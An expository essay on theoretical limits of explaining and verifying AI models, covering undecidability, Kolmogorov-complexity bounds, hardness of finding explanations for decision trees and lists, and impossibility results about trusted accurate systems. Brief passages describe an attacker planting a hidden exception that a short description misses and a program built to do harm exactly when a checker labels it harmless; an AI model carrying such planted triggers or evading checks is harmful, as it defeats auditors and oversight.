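Computing the greatest common divisor is such a property. Suppose a checker for it exists. For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes two numbers, runs P, ignores the result and then runs Euclid's algorithm on the numbers. Q computes the greatest common divisor if P stops, and never returns a result if P doesn't. We could therefore use the checker on Q to determine whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

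No program can always tell whether another program's trace is faithful to its computation. This does not follow directly from Rice's theorem, because the Euclid program and the look-up program can print the same lines and differ only in how they work. A similar argument proves it. Suppose a program Q runs another program P and, if P stops, prints a division that Q never performed. Q then prints an unfaithful line exactly when P stops, so a program that could always tell whether a trace is faithful would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

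People can still verify particular programs, such as one that runs Euclid's algorithm. A company can also require programmers to supply a proof with each program and check the proof in Lean. The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A checker that sometimes returns "cannot tell" can be right whenever it gives a verdict.

For many neural networks, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. One pass through a network always stops, and a digital image can take only finitely many values. Someone could in principle test them all, but in practice there are far too many. Rice's theorem matters more for a language model that can run any program it writes.

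### Short explanations and exact ones

A bank might want a simple rule that always gives the same answer as its network. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) calls a simplified stand-in for a model an explanation, and measures its simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem shows that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input.

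The proof takes a few lines. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that it is more complex. As with Boche and colleagues' theorem about transparency, most of the result follows directly from the definitions.

Many rules have no simple equivalent because there are more rules than short descriptions. If each description is a program written in bits, there is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs have k bits or fewer. Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions. There are 8 possible sets of answers, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for approving or refusing a loan based on them. At most 63 programs have five bits or fewer, so at least 193 of the rules have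 no description that short. With ten questions there are 1,024 sets of answers and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, and fewer than one rule in eight million has a description of 1,000 bits or fewer.

The theorem guarantees only one wrong input, but a counting argument shows that for almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, every description of up to 100 bits is wrong on more than a tenth of the 1,024 sets of answers. Any given rule has fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ others that differ from it on at most a tenth of those sets, so all the descriptions of up to 100 bits together come that close to fewer than 2⁵⁸⁰ rules. However, most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules have no pattern at all, and training programs look for patterns, so the count is weak evidence about the model a bank would use.

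A model's complexity also depends on its answers rather than its size. The network that adds modulo 113 has many weights, yet "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" gives the same answers. A network with a billion weights could have a short exact description too. No general method can determine whether it does, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case.

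Where the theorem does apply, the error may be unimportant. For example, a program might compute the greatest common divisor correctly except for one randomly chosen pair of thousand-digit numbers, for which it answers 0. A complete description of the program has to include that pair, which takes about 6,600 bits. The description "it computes the greatest common divisor" omits the pair but will probably never mislead anyone. If an attacker planted the exception, though, an auditor would need to know the pair.

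Rao also estimates how long an approximate explanation has to be. Suppose a model's inputs lie between 0 and 1 and its output changes no faster than its inputs do. An explanation can divide the range of inputs into equal boxes and give one output for each. Keeping the error within 0.1 then takes 5 boxes for one input, 64 for two and about a trillion for ten. Those numbers are enough for any such model, but some models need far fewer. For example, a model that ignores nine of its ten inputs needs only 5 boxes.

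A local explanation, which covers one decision, has to match the model only in a neighbourhood of similar cases. Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one. The paper also argues that the length a local explanation needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the neighbourhood. However, the proof uses a program that returns the right value for each small region, and it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. The proof works only when a single value is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood.

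Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This conclusion holds for a law that demands a short and exact substitute for every possible model, but a rejected applicant who asks which factors decided the case is asking for much less.

### Explanations that are hard to find

Sometimes a short explanation exists but takes too long to find. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study models that people usually consider transparent. They include decision trees, which ask one question at a time, and decision lists, which apply the first rule that fits. A decision list for loans might read:

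1. If income is low and debts are high, refuse.
2. If the job is new and there is no guarantor, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose an applicant has a low income, high debts, a long-held job and no guarantor. Rule 1 refuses the loan. Ordyniak and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local abductive | Which of the applicant's features guarantee this refusal, whatever the others are? | Low income and high debts |
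| Local contrastive | Which features could change so that the answer changes? | Income alone, or debts alone |
| Global abductive | What pattern guarantees refusal for anyone? | New job and no guarantor |
| Global contrastive | What pattern rules out refusal for anyone? | High income and a long-held job |

An explanation is minimal if it stops being an explanation when any one of its features is removed. The smallest explanation is the one with the fewest features, and it can be much harder to find than a minimal one.

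A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is co-NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose "no" answers are easy to confirm.

Parameterized complexity is the study of whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some quantity k is small, such as the number of features in the explanation. Trying every group of k features out of 100 takes 161,700 trials for k = 3 and about 17 trillion for k = 10. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input and c does not depend on k. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard and W[2]-hard problems have no such method.

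| Task | Single decision tree | Single decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest local contrastive explanation | Fast | NP-hard, W[2]-hard |
| Minimal local abductive explanation | Fast | co-NP-hard |
| Smallest local abductive explanation | NP-hard, W[2]-hard | NP-hard, W[2]-hard |
| Minimal global explanation | Fast | co-NP-hard |
| Smallest global explanation | W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[2]-hard |

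Decision lists are harder to explain than trees in several of these senses, although they look at least as simple. Groups of trees that vote can also be hard to explain, even if every tree is tiny.

The proofs reduce a known hard problem to the problem of finding a smallest explanation. Suppose a machine has sensors a, b, c and d, and a decision tree raises an alarm exactly when the active sensors are a and b, b and c, or c and d. Every sensor is now off, so there is no alarm. "Because b and c are off" is a complete explanation, since every alarm pattern includes b or c. No shorter explanation works, because no single sensor is in all three patterns. In general, the smallest explanation is the smallest set of sensors that includes at least one from every alarm pattern. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard and W[2]-hard.

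It can be hard to tell whether any change to the input would have changed a decision list's answer. For example, a list might have approval rules with three conditions each, followed by "otherwise, refuse". If the rules cover every possible applicant, everyone is approved, so the minimal explanation of an approval is empty. Deciding whether such rules cover every applicant is co-NP-hard.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves similar results for neural networks, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, which base each prediction on the most similar stored examples. In the proof for trees, each clause of a 3-SAT formula becomes a small tree that adds a penalty when the clause is false. An input change that brings the total penalty to zero then gives values that satisfy the whole formula.

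These are all worst-case results. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), computers can explain nearest-neighbour models with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples in under two minutes, even for NP-hard versions of the problem. For decision lists, Ordyniak and colleagues give a method for finding the smallest contrastive explanation in time proportional to aᵏ times the square of the list's length, where a is the largest number of conditions in a rule and k is the number of features in the explanation. If rules have at most three conditions and the explanation has four features, aᵏ is only 81.

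People also seldom need the smallest explanation. The answers along a decision tree's path always guarantee its output, and anyone can read them off. For a decision list, the conditions of the rule that applied and one failed condition from each earlier rule are enough. If the 50th rule applied, though, that explanation could be too long to help much.

### What the refuted hypothesis had supported

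None of Ordyniak and colleagues' theorems depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026. Most are hardness results, which prove that one problem is at least as hard as another and need no unproved assumption. Concluding that the NP-hard and co-NP-hard problems have no fast method requires the assumption that P and NP differ. For the W[1]-hard and W[2]-hard problems, it requires the assumption that FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, differs from W[1]. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* also relies on P and NP being different.

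Ordyniak and colleagues prove that no fast method exists for finding a smallest global explanation of a decision tree unless FPT equals W[1], but they don't know whether the problem is NP-hard.

The refutation leaves both assumptions open, but it removes an argument for the second. Fortnow explains in a post on Computational Complexity that the hypothesis implied no method could find k points in a network that are all linked to one another much faster than by trying every group of k points, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. FPT and W[1] would then have had to differ. Ordyniak and colleagues' proof for global explanations starts from a version of this network problem. Combined with the hypothesis, the proof would also have shown that no method can find the smallest global explanation of a tree much faster than by trying every group of k features.

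That stronger conclusion is now unproven, though Fortnow points out that consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Szeider, who also worked on the explanation theorems, notes that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a false premise. The refutation doesn't make any model easier to explain in practice, because the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer.

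### A program that asks about itself

Another group of theorems asks whether a machine that people can rely on could also reason as well as they do. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that may answer a problem or respond "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. Responding "don't know" is not an error.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
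- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always stop. A itself always responds, and always gives the same response to the same question. Someone then writes a program G that does the following:

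1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A responds "yes", loop forever.
3. If A responds anything else, stop.

G can ask about itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. There are three possible outcomes:

| A's response | What G does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it always stops" | Loops forever | A is wrong |
| "No, it does not" | Stops | A is wrong |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A makes no error but has not solved the problem |

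An accurate system has to answer "don't know". Someone who trusts A can rule out the top two rows and conclude that G stops, which solves a problem that A cannot. Without that trust, the person could not tell which row applies. If A had to answer yes or no, the table would be essentially Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it stops.

The full proof also covers systems that respond at random or sometimes run forever. In this version, G receives a program P and a supposed record of A judging P, instead of running A itself. G checks the record line by line, which always takes a finite time. If the record is valid and ends with A approving P, G runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise, G stops. An accurate A approves only programs that stop, so G always stops. But if A could approve G, someone could give G its own text and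 the record of that approval. G's output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

The theorem extends to other semantic properties under some conditions on A. For example, if A checks whether programs are harmless, G can be written to do harm exactly when A labels it harmless. An accurate A can never label G harmless, so G never does harm, and everyone who trusts A knows this.

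There is also a version with a time limit. Let G stop if A outputs that G will not stop within a trillion steps, and otherwise loop forever. If A gave that output early enough, G would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to run for nearly a trillion steps or output "don't know", while a person who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that G will not stop in time.

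Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results are for the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Every failure in their proofs comes from a problem built around the system's own responses. They suggest such problems may become plausible when systems have general abilities, but give no example from practice.

### The same question in different words

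People can usually give the same correct answer to differently worded versions of a question. The paradox in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) is that a machine that tries to do this, and always answers, must make mistakes on problems that a less flexible machine gets right.

One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, where the goal is to choose how long to use each so that the total time is as short as possible. If the treatments deliver the drug at rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should have only the second, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time.

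A question can give a rate as a number or as a program that approximates the number ever more closely. To see how the paradox arises, suppose the second rate is always 1/2 and the first is either exactly 1/2 or differs from it by 1/2ʲ for some whole number j. The collection then contains infinitely many problems, but the two rates are equal in only one of them.

If each problem comes in only one wording, a specialised system can always be right. It stores an answer for the one wording of the tie, and for every other question it approximates the rates until it can determine which is larger.

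Now suppose the system must accept every wording and always answer. Someone can write a question in which the program for the first rate runs a copy of the system on that same question. Until the copy answers, the program gives 1/2 as its approximation. What it does next depends on the answer:

- If the system gives the first treatment more than one second, the program settles on a rate slightly below 1/2. The patient should have had only the second treatment.
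- If the system gives the first treatment one second or less, the program settles on a rate slightly above 1/2. The patient should have had only the first treatment.

The system is wrong either way, however much time and memory it has. Bastounis and colleagues show how to construct such questions from a system's code, and prove that there are infinitely many. In MATLAB, the shortest questions they construct are at most 3,300 characters longer than the system's code.

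They also prove that checking the system's answers is harder than solving the problems, even for a checker that has a correct solution, because a problem may have several. For example, someone who asks for a prime number and knows that 7 is correct still has to work out whether 91 is.

Some correct answers cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Suppose the first rate is 1/2 unless a search through all possible proofs finds a contradiction in those axioms, in which case it is slightly higher. If the axioms are consistent, the rates are equal and "one second each" is correct. But proving this would mean proving that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Bastounis and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's. By "explanation" they mean a proof that the answer is right, so the result concerns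 faithfulness to the task. The system could still faithfully record how it got the answer, for example that it looked it up.

### How "I don't know" helps

A system that may say "I don't know" can accept every wording without making a mistake. It receives a time limit with each question and approximates the two rates. If it finds that one is clearly larger before the time runs out, it says "I know" and gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

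If the first rate is 1/2 + 1/2²⁰, about a millionth above 1/2, the system needs about 20 rounds of approximation. For every problem except the tie, a long enough limit produces an answer, but the system always returns "I don't know" for the tie.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that the system needs the limit. Without it, the system would have to recognize every wording of the tie to know when to give up, and no program can do that. It can confirm that a question is answerable by answering it, but not having found an answer yet doesn't show that the question is unanswerable. They compare this to a person who tries a problem for a while and then gives up.

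When the two treatments tie, every way of dividing the dose is correct, yet the system outputs "I don't know" because it may answer only when it can prove its answer is right. A doctor who could not tell the two rates apart would choose one of the treatments.

### Whether people do any better

The same kind of argument applies to people. Suppose Ann, a careful colleague, always responds "yes", "no" or "don't know", and someone asks her, "Will you respond to this question with anything other than 'yes'?" If she says "yes" or "no", she is wrong. If she says "don't know", the correct answer was "yes", as anyone who trusts her could have worked out beforehand. Ann is therefore not a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

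A second program, given the assumption that A is accurate, could also prove that G stops. The theorem's limit therefore applies to A, the system that G queries, but not to the people or machines that observe A. Retraining does not remove the problem, because if engineers train a new version of A to answer correctly about G, someone can write another program that queries the new version about the program's own behavior.

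John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can. Critics reply that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the Lucas-Penrose argument and say they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning, but the name "human-level" makes their theorem sound closer to that claim than it is.

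Bastounis and colleagues accept, as part of their conclusion, that people are fallible in the same way. Their argument is weaker where it assumes that a machine with human-like intelligence must reason consistently about arithmetic. People often don't, like the doctor swayed by the wording of a survival rate. A machine could imitate that doctor convincingly without meeting the assumption.

The length of the failing questions is another difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a human-like machine must accept questions of any length, because a person could scroll to the end of any string of digits and read the last one. But no person could follow a question that contains the code of a large system, which is much harder than finding one digit. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic. This helps if the program has a separate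 arithmetic section, but in a neural network the same weights may handle arithmetic and much else.

### Weaker standards

These theorems can still apply to systems that allow for uncertainty. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider randomized systems that need only be calibrated. If such a system ever says that a program stops, it must say so with a frequency within 25 percentage points of the probability that the program stops. They prove that for every calibrated system that always responds, some program provably stops with probability at least 99%, yet the system always says "don't know" about it.

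Bastounis and colleagues similarly prove that no randomized checker can answer every question with a better than even chance of being right. If one could, a program could work through the checker's possible coin tosses until more than half of the total probability supported one verdict. That verdict would always be right, but they have already shown that no checker can always be right. The result doesn't prevent a checker from being right on 95% of the questions that people actually ask.

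Limiting the length of questions does avoid the paradox. A table could store a correct answer to every question of up to a million characters, in every wording. The table would be far longer than that, so any question built from its code would exceed the limit.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem also depends on what counts as an answer. A could respond "don't know" about G and add, "If I am accurate, G stops." The added sentence is true and states everything the trusting person has proved. The definition still counts A's response as a failure, because the official response is "don't know".

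For the two treatments, accepting any plan whose total time is within a thousandth of a second of the shortest would be enough. A system could then always give an acceptable answer by approximating the rates closely enough and choosing the treatment that seems faster. But when the rates are nearly equal, it could still recommend different treatments for two wordings of the same question.
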